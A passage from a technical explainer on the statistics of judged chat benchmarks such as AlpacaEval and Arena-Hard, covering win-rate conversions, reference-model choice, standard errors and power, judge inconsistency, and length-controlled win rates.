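In all three families, the gap between the 7B and 70B models is larger in points but smaller in log-odds when the reference is stronger. The gap in points is smaller against a weaker reference because win rates are compressed as they approach 100%. The change in log-odds may arise because models lose to weak and strong references through different kinds of failure. Against text-davinci-003, Xwin-LM-7B lost on about 102 prompts and Xwin-LM-70B on about 36. If the larger model mainly avoids serious failures, its advantage in log-odds will be larger against a weak reference than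 against a strong one.

The evidence for this pattern is limited. The figures in the first column have large sampling errors in log-odds, and the two WizardLM models are different versions. Ivison and colleagues measured 91.4% for Llama-2-13B-Chat against text-davinci-003, ten points above the figure here, so how the answers were generated may matter a great deal.

If the pattern is general, the estimates for Tülu 2 are probably too high. Those estimates, that the 70B model would win 70% to 77% of direct comparisons with the 7B model, came from win rates of 74% to 95% against text-davinci-003. Estimates from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 are less prone to this problem because they are based mostly on win rates between 25% and 81%.

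### Judges with non-transitive preferences

Even on a single prompt, a judge can prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that such non-transitive preferences are common in model judges, and more common in weaker ones. Xu and colleagues measured how often these preferences occur on AlpacaEval and how much they affect rankings.

The team compared 20 models, from Vicuna-13B to GPT-4o, on all 805 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair of answers twice in each order, and the team averaged its four preferences. An average between 47.5% and 52.5% counted as a tie.

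The verdicts were non-transitive on 8.5% of prompts among three closely matched models (Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4), and on 4.0% among three models far apart in quality. Many of these cases involved ties, such as when A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. Without the tie range, the shares fell to 2.9% for the closely matched models and 0.25% for the others.

Of the 68 non-transitive cases among the closely matched models, 67 were on prompts where swapping the order of two answers changed at least one verdict. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict made it less sensitive to order but raised the number of non-transitive cases to 153. Giving it a checklist of criteria reduced the number only from 68 to 64.

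Averaging over 805 prompts removed most of the cycles, in which three models beat one another in a circle. Xu and colleagues found none with four judgments per pair and one with a single judgment in random order: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

Smaller departures from the Bradley-Terry model remained. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of comparisons against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Under the Bradley-Terry model, GPT-4 Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%, which is about 33 rating points higher.

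Such departures changed many rankings. Xu and colleagues ranked all 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the reference. Only four models held the same position in every ranking. Between two rankings chosen at random, 61% of the models kept their position on average.

Keeping the exact same rank is a strict test, because if one model drops from fifth place to tenth, five others each move up a place even though their order relative to one another hasn't changed. Sampling error would also swap some models of nearly equal strength. The result shows that small differences in rank are unreliable, but the broad order from weak to strong models can still hold.

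### Comparing every model with every other

A round-robin tournament does not require a reference model. The judge compares every model with every other, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns the results into ratings. Each model's rating depends on its results against 19 opponents instead of one, so an unusual result against any single opponent matters less.

Xu and colleagues tested whether this improved agreement with Chatbot Arena, using two measures of how similarly two lists rank the same models. Spearman correlation compares the models' positions in the two lists. Kendall correlation is the share of model pairs that the lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so identical rankings score 100%.

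| Method | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs in a different order from Arena, of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 |
| Round-robin | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 |
| Fixed reference, length-controlled | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 |
| Round-robin, length-controlled | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 |

The round-robin put four or five more pairs of models in the same order as Arena. This is a modest gain, and correcting for answer length helped much more. Ranking 20 models by round-robin also takes 190 pairings, compared with 19 against a fixed reference.

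To reduce the number of matches, Xu and colleagues developed a method that places new models one at a time, somewhat like a binary search. Each new model is first compared with a random opponent and given a provisional rating. It is then compared with the model whose rating is closest, and the ratings are updated before the next match. Placing a model in a list of 20 takes about five opponents. This method agreed with Arena nearly as well as the full tournament did.

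The tournament results can also be used to check the conversion from win rates to direct comparisons. Llama 3 8B won 22.6% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, and the 70B version won 33.2%. Those rates imply a gap of 92 rating points, or a 63% win rate for the 70B model against the 8B model. Their tournament ratings were 1110 for the 8B model and 1210 for the 70B, and that 100-point gap implies a 64% win rate. At least in this family, comparing the models with a single strong reference produced almost the same estimate as the full tournament.

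The two methods agreed less well for models near the bottom of the scale. The win rates of Mistral 7B (14.7%) and Vicuna-13B (6.7%) imply a gap of 152 points, but the models were 219 points apart in the tournament.

A round-robin rating is also limited, because it depends on which models take part. In the three-player example, the tournament ranked player 2 first because player 2 beat the weakest player so often. Adding many weak models to a tournament would similarly favour models that rarely fail badly.

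### Which reference ranks models best?

Benchmark designers often use a leading model as the reference because they assume it sets a high standard. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. They had five open-weight judges compare every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, which gave 866,250 comparisons. From these verdicts, they could work out what the ranking would have been with each model as the only reference.

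For each judge, they compared these rankings with the one based on all pairs and with Arena's ranking from September 2025. The next table gives results for six of the references with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. A pair of models counts as misplaced if its order differs from that in the all-pairs ranking.

| Reference | Informative comparisons | Misplaced pairs, of 231 | Kendall correlation with Arena |
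|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 61.1% | 6 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 32B | 59.0% | 11 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.8% | 5 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 53.7% | 15 | 0.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.9% | 20 | 0.45 |
| o3 | 45.5% | 21 | 0.32 |

OpenAI's o3 was the strongest model in the set and the worst reference. References of middling strength, such as Gemma 3 27B, did best. With all five judges, the ranking based on o3 agreed least with both the all-pairs ranking and Arena. With GPT-OSS 120B as the judge, that ranking misplaced 39 pairs.

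The evidence against weak references is less consistent. Llama 4 Maverick was a poor reference with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge but better than average with GPT-OSS 120B. On AlpacaEval, however, the weakest of 11 models, Falcon 40B, was by far the worst reference, misplacing 11 of 55 pairs. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo was second worst, with six, while Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B each misplaced only one.

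Many comparisons with a very strong or very weak reference give no information about which of two other models is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative about two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the reference. If both lose clearly, the prompt doesn't show which is better. As the reference, o3 beat all 21 other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Only 45% of the comparisons with it were informative, even counting a narrow loss as different from a clear one. The highest share in the study was 61%, with o3 Mini as the reference.

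A simple calculation shows why middling references do better. Suppose the only verdicts are win and loss, and two models each beat the reference with probability p, independently of each other. The chance that their verdicts differ is

2p(1 − p).

This share is 50% when p is one half and 9.5% when p is 95%. It depends on the same p(1 − p) factor as compression, so both problems are worst when p is near 0 or 1. With only wins and losses, even an ideal reference leaves about half of the comparisons uninformative. o3 Mini can exceed this limit when verdicts also record the margin of victory.

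Across the 22 references, informativeness explained 59% of the variation in how well the rankings matched the all-pairs ranking. Estimates of informativeness from only ten prompts and at least three models had a correlation of more than 0.86 with the full results and reliably identified the worst references. When informativeness is low, an evaluator also needs more prompts to separate two models.

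The choice of reference affected agreement with Arena at least as much as the choice of judge did. But comparing all pairs of models improved agreement only slightly over using a typical reference. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the Kendall correlation with Arena was 0.495 for the all-pairs ranking and averaged 0.480 for a single reference. Comparing all pairs mainly helps by removing the risk of choosing a bad reference, and it doesn't correct for differences between the judge's preferences and people's.

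Whether a model is "middling" depends on the models under test, so no reference is best for every purpose. The 22 models were mostly strong, and o3 Mini ranked near the middle. Small open models score much lower against it. Qwen3-4B, for example, scored 14.8% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A better reference for comparing one family's sizes from 7B to 70B would be a model about as good as the family's middle sizes.

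### How to read a published win rate

A win rate of 50% means the judge preferred the model's answers as often as the reference's. It doesn't mean half of the model's answers were good, or that the two models are equal on every kind of request. Llama-2-70B-Chat's 51% against GPT-4 could come from many wins on casual questions and many losses on mathematics.

The reference is also a fixed set of answers, one for each prompt. If an answer happens to be wrong, most models will win on that prompt, and testing more models won't average out that effect.

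Win rates against different references aren't comparable. The second version of Xwin-LM-13B won 70% of comparisons with GPT-4, while ChatGPT won 89% with text-davinci-003, yet Xwin-LM did better than ChatGPT against all three references. Converting both figures to log-odds gives only a rough estimate, since the Xwin-LM predictions were off by 7 to 22 points. *AlpacaEval*'s documentation describes how to use its length-control regression to predict win rates against other references, but that regression also assumes that log-odds are additive.

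Xwin-LM's developers announced that their 70B model was the first to surpass GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Its win rate against text-davinci-003 was 0.29 points higher than GPT-4's, a difference of about two prompts out of 805. Its 60.6% win rate in direct comparisons with GPT-4 was much better evidence that the judge preferred its answers to GPT-4's.

Comparing a 70B model directly with a 7B model from the same family is usually the better way to measure how much better the larger one is. A direct comparison requires no assumption about how log-odds combine. It also needs half as many judgments, because with an outside reference each model has to be judged against the reference separately. The larger model will probably win between 60% and 80% of the time, where compression is mild.

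Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs when there are no more than three models. A family with 7B, 13B and 70B versions has three pairs, so this takes as many judgments as comparing each version with an outside reference. With more models, they suggest comparing only the pairs of interest unless the aim is a full ranking. For a full ranking, they advise using a middling model as the reference, checking it on a small sample and publishing its informativeness with the results.

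## How large must a difference in win rate be to exceed noise?

If a reader has only the published win rates, two models scoring near 50% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts must differ by about 5 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models prompt by prompt can lower that threshold to about 3.5 points. The gap between a 7B and a 70B model from the same family is usually well above both thresholds, while the gap between neighbouring sizes is often close to them.

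### The standard error of one win rate

Suppose a model would beat the reference on a share p of all prompts like those in the benchmark. Each verdict is then 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. The variance of a verdict, which is its average squared distance from p, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Averaging n independent verdicts divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured win rate and p:

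SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 805 prompts, the standard error is 1.8 points at a win rate of 50%, 1.6 at 70% and 0.8 at 95%. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured win rate. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

In log-odds, the standard error is 1/√(np(1 − p)), which is larger near 100%: 0.16 at 95%, compared with 0.07 at 50%.

The formula slightly overstates the standard error when a benchmark gives half credit for ties or records preferences as probabilities, because such scores vary less than wins and losses. If a model wins 40% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 40%, the standard error with 805 prompts is 1.6 points, while the formula gives 1.8. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends calculating the variance directly from the scores, which works in every case.

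Miller treats a benchmark's prompts as a random sample from an unlimited supply of similar ones, and the standard error covers chance variation in which prompts are sampled. It also covers chance variation in the model's answers and the judge's verdicts, since each recorded verdict already contains both. It doesn't cover anything that affects all the prompts together, such as an unrepresentative prompt set or a judge's systematic preferences. Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that a raw judged win rate is a biased estimate of how often people would prefer the model.

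More data can even make an interval less trustworthy. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three model judges score 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches under five wordings of the instructions. With 2,000 matches, only 78% of the nominal 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the average over all fifteen combinations, a lower share than with 100 matches. The extra matches narrowed the intervals but left them centred on the result from one judge and one wording.

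### Repeated prompts and small samples

The formula also assumes that verdicts are independent. Arena-Hard v0.1's 1,000 judgments per model come from only 500 prompts, so n is 500. Translations of the same prompt aren't independent either. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 250 questions in ten languages, and Miller found that its true standard error was 1.9 times the value calculated as if all 2,500 were independent. A clustered standard error corrects for this by allowing for correlation within each group of related prompts. The translated version of Arena-Hard also needs a clustered standard error.

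With few prompts, the usual interval is too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many evaluations with known true scores. At 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

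For a model that wins 19 of 20 comparisons, the usual interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%, while Wilson's runs from 76% to 99%. The choice matters much less on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, where the usual interval for a win rate of 95.1% is 93.6% to 96.6% and Wilson's is 93.4% to 96.4%.

### Two comparisons from 2023

The first AlpacaEval leaderboard placed Guanaco-65B just above Vicuna-13B, at 71.8% and 70.4%. According to *AlpacaEval*, each win rate had a standard error of 1.6 points. If the two errors are independent, their squares add, so the standard error of the difference is

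√(1.6² + 1.6²) = 2.3 points.

The difference of 1.4 points therefore has a 95% interval from about −3 to +6. The leaderboard's order doesn't establish that the judge preferred the 65B model overall, or that the two models were equally good.

Ivison and colleagues printed their Tülu 2 win rates without error bars, but the formula can supply them.

| Tuning | Step | Difference (points) | Standard error | 95% interval | Difference in standard errors |
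|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 7B to 13B | 5.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 to 9.1 | 2.4 |
| Instruction tuning | 13B to 70B | 7.7 | 1.9 | 4.0 to 11.4 | 4.1 |
| With DPO | 7B to 13B | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 to 7.6 | 2.7 |
| With DPO | 13B to 70B | 5.6 | 1.3 | 3.0 to 8.2 | 4.2 |

The differences at all four steps exceed 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance. Those from 13B to 70B are almost certainly not noise, but the true gain from 7B to 13B could be from about one to nine points.

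Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a poor substitute for this calculation. Before DPO, the difference between the 7B and 13B models was significant even though their intervals, 70.9% to 76.9% and 76.1% to 81.7%, overlapped.

It takes much more data to show that a gap has changed than to show that it exists. DPO appeared to widen the gap between Tülu 2's 7B and 70B models from 0.83 to 1.22 in log-odds, but that change is only 1.7 standard errors. The gap also widened on MT-Bench, so the change may be real, though AlpacaEval alone doesn't establish it. The instruction-tuned models appeared to improve less per doubling in size above 13B (0.23) than below it (0.31), but that difference is only half a standard error and could easily be chance.

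Tülu 3's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 49.8% at 70B to 51.4% at 405B. If these are treated as ordinary win rates, the 1.6-point difference has an interval from about −3 to +6.5. Llama 3.1's gain of 5.1 points over the same range of sizes lies inside that interval, so the two families may have gained the same amount.

### Comparing models prompt by prompt

These intervals are wider than necessary because they treat the two models as if they had answered different prompts. Both models answer the same prompts and are compared with the same stored reference answers, so their results tend to be correlated. For example, if a reference answer is poor, both models will probably beat it. Subtracting one model's win rate from the other's cancels this shared variation.

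Miller's paired method subtracts the two models' scores on each prompt and calculates the standard error from those differences:

SE(A − B) = √(Var(s_A − s_B)/n) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B).

Here s_A and s_B are the two models' scores on a prompt, and r is the correlation between them. When r is zero, this is the unpaired formula. For Guanaco-65B and Vicuna-13B, a correlation of 0.5 would narrow the interval to between −1.7 and +4.5 points. The correlation would have to exceed 0.9 for the difference of 1.4 points to be significant.

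When every verdict is a win or a loss, the difference in win rate depends only on the prompts where the two models get different verdicts. Tülu 2 13B won about 40 more prompts than the 7B model. If their results were independent, they would get different verdicts on about 291 of the 805 prompts. Suppose they actually got different verdicts on only 200, with the 13B model winning 120 and the 7B model 80. The standard error would fall from 2.1 points to 1.7, and the same 40-prompt difference would equal 2.8 standard errors instead of 2.4.

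Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. This corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.5 between the two models' scores. All of Wang's data came from tests with right and wrong answers, so the correlation may differ for judged chat answers.

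Most papers print only one win rate per model, so readers can't calculate the correlation, but AlpacaEval's maintainers publish the judge's verdict on every prompt for every model on the leaderboard. Using paired tests, they found that 150 randomly chosen prompts were enough to separate 74 of 78 pairs of models. The models ranged from very weak to GPT-4 and most pairs were far apart, so closer pairs may need more prompts.

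Comparing the two models directly is even more efficient and takes half as many judgments. Under the Bradley-Terry model, Tülu 2's results imply that the 13B model would win 57% of direct comparisons with the 7B. Over 805 prompts, that would be 3.9 standard errors above 50%.

### How many prompts are enough?

A true difference exactly at the significance threshold would be missed about half the time, since luck is as likely to push the measured difference below the threshold as above it. Evaluators therefore plan for power, the probability of detecting a difference of a given size, and usually aim for 80%. Miller gives the number of prompts required as

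n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²,

where δ is the true difference and V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a prompt. The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. In Miller's example, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. That example uses scores that vary smoothly between 0 and 1. Verdicts of win or loss vary more, and for two models near 50% with a correlation of 0.5, the same formula gives about 2,180 prompts.

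The next table applies these formulas to the sizes of the common benchmarks, assuming win rates near 50% and, in the paired columns, a correlation of 0.5.

| Prompts | Smallest significant difference, unpaired | Smallest significant difference, paired | True difference detected 80% of the time, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (Arena-Hard v2.0, creative writing) | 8.8 points | 6.2 points | 8.9 points |
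| 500 (Arena-Hard v0.1) | 6.2 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| 750 (Arena-Hard v2.0, all prompts) | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 805 (AlpacaEval) | 4.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 3,000 (for comparison) | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The thresholds for Arena-Hard v0.1 are approximate because its scoring gives extra weight to strong verdicts.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the sign test, which counts how often each model does better on informative prompts, those where the two models get different verdicts against the reference. The test then checks whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split. Their calculation allows 5% false alarms and requires 80% power. The last two columns give the total number of prompts needed with their most and least informative references.

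| Split on informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3 Mini as reference (61% informative) | Total with o3 as reference (45% informative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60 to 40 | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65 to 35 | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70 to 30 | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75 to 25 | 23 | 38 | 52 |

The 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0 are too few to detect a 55 to 45 split reliably with any of the references tested, but more than enough for a 60 to 40 split. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the margin of each verdict, needs fewer prompts than the sign test. With an average reference, it needs 930 prompts to detect the 55 to 45 split, while the sign test needs 1,143.

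These figures are for a one-sided test, which looks for an advantage in only one direction. This is reasonable for comparing a 70B model with a 7B model from the same family, because the evaluator expects the larger one to win. If either model might be better, the test should be two-sided, and detecting a 55 to 45 split takes about 783 informative prompts instead of 617.

If two models' verdicts are independent, the split on informative prompts equals the direct win rate that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. For models of about 7B and 70B from the same family, that rate was between 61% and 80%, so a few hundred prompts are enough to show which is better. For Tülu 2 13B against the 7B, the predicted rate is 57%, which falls between the first two rows, so showing which is better would take roughly 500 to 700 prompts.

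### When the judge changes its verdict

A model judge may give a different verdict if asked again about the same two answers. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge*, measured how often this happens with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each judged 29 pairs of answers 50 times, with the order of the answers randomised. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from that judge's most common verdict on the same pair.

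The flips were concentrated in a minority of questions. The median flip rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge had rates above 20% on eight of the 29 questions. Yagubyan chose pairs of good, closely matched answers, so flips should be rarer when one answer is clearly better. Some of the flips probably reflect position bias, since the order of the answers changed between repeats.

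Setting the judge's temperature to zero, which makes it choose its most probable output, reduced the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. AlpacaEval's original judge also ran at temperature zero, but 14.6% of its verdicts differed from the majority of its other verdicts on the same pair. Among human raters, with a different person giving each verdict on a pair, 34.3% of verdicts differed from the majority of the others.

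Yagubyan warns that a flip rate of 13.6% means about 14 wrong outcomes in a 100-question benchmark, enough to reverse the order of close models. However, flips in opposite directions largely cancel. At that rate, about 109 of AlpacaEval's 805 verdicts would differ from the judge's usual choice, but their net effect on the win rate would have a standard error of at most 1.2 points. The standard error of 1.8 points that the formula gives at a 50% win rate already includes this effect.

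Repeating each judgment many times could therefore reduce the standard error from 1.8 points to 1.3 at best. Yagubyan found that a single verdict matched the majority of 50 repeats 86.6% of the time, and that it took the majority of 11 repeats to reach 95%. For a whole benchmark, the same money is usually better spent on new prompts, which reduce every kind of sampling error. Repeats are more useful when the verdict on each prompt matters, for example when choosing pairs of answers for preference tuning.

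### New answers and new training runs

The tested model's answers also vary, because it usually samples each word at random. A benchmark normally records one answer per prompt, and a second run would produce different answers and a slightly different win rate. Evaluators can reduce this noise by collecting several answers to each prompt and averaging their scores. In an example by Miller where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question reduce the variance of the average score by a third, and four reduce it by half. Collecting more answers can never reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the choice of questions also contributes to the variance.

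Wang found that randomness in the answers usually contributed more to the paired error than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, combining pairing with averaging lowered the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. On a judged benchmark, each extra answer needs its own judgment, and the reference still has only one answer per prompt.

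Lowering the model's temperature is a poor way to reduce noise. Miller points out that it changes the behaviour being tested and can even increase the variation between questions.

Training adds noise too, because the order of the data and other random choices affect the finished model. *A Teacher Is Worth A Million Instructions* (Kothari, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) reports MT-Bench scores for Mistral 7B tuned with six recipes, with five runs of each. The standard deviation ranged from 0.03 to 0.37 across recipes and was highest for ordinary fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples. With a standard deviation of 0.37, two single runs would typically differ by about 0.5, more than the 0.40 that separated Tülu 2's 7B and 13B models. With the steadier recipes, a gap of 0.40 would far exceed the noise.

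Wang also compared models that differed only in their training seed, the number that sets these random choices. More pairs differed significantly than chance would produce on NQ, a question-answering test, but fewer did on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage. A real difference between two trained models can therefore come from the seed rather than from their size or recipe.

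Someone choosing between two released models needs to know only which is better, not why. A claim about the effect of parameter count needs more evidence, because developers usually train only one model of each size, and a difference between two models could be due to luck in training. The Tülu 2 models kept the same order under all five kinds of tuning that Ivison and colleagues tested, so a lucky tuning run is an unlikely explanation. But all five sets shared the same base models and prompts, so the result doesn't rule out luck in pretraining.

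### Choosing among many models

The usual significance threshold allows a 5% chance of a false positive in each comparison. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so if all twenty were equally good, about nine or ten pairs would still appear to differ significantly.

*evalci* (2026), a program for comparing evaluation results, offers two standard corrections for multiple comparisons and applies them to every pair of models, including pairs a user might prefer not to report. Both start from p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equal. Holm's method limits the chance of one or more false alarms. With m comparisons, it tests the smallest p-value against 0.05/m, the next against 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share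 of false alarms among the differences declared significant.

Tülu 2's three instruction-tuned models form three pairs. The weakest result, between 7B and 13B, has a p-value of 0.018. It is significant under Holm's method, which compares the largest p-value last, against 0.05, but would narrowly miss significance under the simpler Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value against 0.05/3, or about 0.017.

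Reporting only the best of several versions inflates a win rate, just as it inflates an Arena rating. If a developer tests ten equally good versions on AlpacaEval, the highest win rate will overstate that version's true win rate by about 2 to 3 points on average, depending on how strongly the versions' results are correlated. Retesting the chosen version on new prompts removes this bias.

On Chatbot Arena, the advantage from picking the best of several variants shrinks as votes accumulate. Messing estimated that the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 45 rating points with a median of 163 matches per model, but about 10 points with 3,464 votes. If a single model judge with fixed instructions replaced the voters, the gain would still be 41 points with 3,464 votes, because extra matches don't average out that judge's quirks.

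### Significant differences and useful ones

Statistical significance shows only that a difference is unlikely to be zero. With 9,604 direct comparisons, a win rate of 51% would be significant, but the better model would win only two more requests per hundred than the other. Few users would notice so small a difference, and it would rarely justify buying a second graphics card.

It is also a mistake to treat a non-significant difference as proof that two models are equally good. To test for equivalence, the evaluator decides in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, then declares the models equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within that limit in either direction. Suppose a user sets the limit at 5 points. For Guanaco-65B and Vicuna-13B, the unpaired interval runs from −2.3 to +5.1, so equivalence narrowly fails. If the two models' results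 had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would run from −1.2 to +4.0, and the user could choose the much smaller Vicuna with some confidence.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests of this kind together with a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model. Chat evaluators could run the same null test. If significant differences appear between a model and itself in many more than 5% of trials, the method's error bars are too small.

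A win rate also counts a barely better answer the same as one that fixes a serious mistake. In Yagubyan's study, the judges usually picked a winner, but when they scored each answer separately, the average gap was only 0.19 points out of ten for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Tülu 2 improved most with size in extraction, reasoning and mathematics, so a user who mostly works on those tasks may gain more from the 70B model than its overall win rate suggests.

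## How much of a gap between sizes comes from answer length and style?

In the model families with published figures, answer length explains little of the gap between small and large models. Correcting for length changes the larger model's predicted win rate against the smaller one by at most about four percentage points, and widens the gap as often as it narrows it. Length matters more when comparing models from different families, because changing verbosity alone can shift a win rate more than a tenfold increase in size.

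### One model at three lengths

Dubois and colleagues had six models answer the AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts in three ways: as usual, when told to give as much detail as possible, and when told to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information. The models' weights, the reference answers and the judge stayed the same. The table gives the raw and length-controlled win rates.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Usual: raw | Usual: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
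|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 15.8% | 9.2% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 22.0% |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.0% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 2.9% | 6.8% |

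GPT-4 Turbo is the reference model, so its usual answers score exactly 50%. One sentence in the prompt moved its raw win rate by 1.80 in log-odds, more than the 1.38 gap between Qwen2.5 7B and 72B on Arena-Hard. Verbosity can also change the order of models. Claude 2.1 normally scores below Mixtral, but when told to give detail, it scores well above Mixtral's usual answers.

People like longer answers too. According to *AlpacaEval*'s documentation, when two answers differed by more than 30 characters, human raters chose the longer one 64% of the time and GPT-4 chose it 68% of the time. Always picking the longer answer matches the majority of raters in 62% of cases, compared with 66% for a single human rater. *AlpacaEval* originally didn't correct for length because people and the judge had similar preferences. It added a correction after the leaderboard showed that developers could exploit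 the judge's preference.

### How length control works

To calculate the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. It predicts the log-odds that model m beats the reference model b on prompt x:

log-odds = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x.

The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the general difference in strength between the two models, as in a Bradley-Terry fit.

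In the length term, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the reference answer, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts depend on length. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends, so each extra paragraph counts for less as the difference in length grows. Its value is 0.76 when the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference, and 0.96 when it is two standard deviations longer.

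The prompt term accounts for the reference model being better at some tasks than others. γ_x is the difficulty of the prompt, and ψ_m − ψ_b describes how much that difficulty affects this pair of models.

The last step sets the length term to zero, converts the remaining log-odds to a probability for each prompt, and averages:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × E[1 / (1 + exp(−((θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x)))].

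Suppose the model and prompt terms add up to −0.4 on some prompt, φ is 1, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference. The length term then adds 0.76, so the predicted log-odds are 0.36, a 59% chance of winning. Without the length term they are −0.4, a 40% chance.

The result is symmetric, like an ordinary win rate. The regression estimates prompt difficulty once, using all the models together, and fits the other coefficients separately for each model. Adding a model to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change existing scores.

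With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's results range only from 41.9% to 51.6%, or 0.39 in log-odds. Across the models, the spread between the three kinds of answer fell from about 25% of the average win rate to 10%, but Alpaca-7B's range in log-odds did not shrink.

Length control also raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. That improvement narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07), but Xu and colleagues' tournament of 20 models also agreed much better with Arena after a length correction. Dubois and colleagues tried two simpler corrections, which helped less. One averaged a model's win rate on prompts where its answer was longer with its win rate on prompts where its answer was shorter, which gave a correlation of 0.95. The other divided the win rate by a function of the average length difference, which gave 0.96.

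The correction mostly raised proprietary models, which tended to write shorter answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters, compared with 2,049 for the reference, and its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. A version of Mistral that the company Snorkel had tuned with DPO averaged 2,616 characters, and its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, about level with GPT-4's corrected rate.

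Developers can still game the corrected score, for example by cutting an answer to a few characters whenever it would probably lose, so that the regression attributes the loss to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled one was 25.9%. Adding a penalty that keeps φ small reduced the gamed score to 12.2%. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's guide to the benchmark, reports that the highest entry on the final leaderboard of December 2024 was "NullModel", an adversarial entry built to demonstrate such gaming, at 86.5%.

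### Do larger models write longer answers?

Ivison and colleagues report that the larger Tülu 2 models wrote shorter answers after instruction tuning, averaging 1,248 characters at 7B, 1,034 at 13B and 1,011 at 70B. The 70B model had the highest win rate with answers about a fifth shorter than the 7B model's, so length can't explain its lead.

DPO lengthened the answers at every size, to 1,437 characters at 7B and 1,414 at both larger sizes. The increase was 15% at 7B and 40% at 70B, which removed almost all of the 70B model's disadvantage in length. That may be one reason the gap between the two appeared to widen after DPO.

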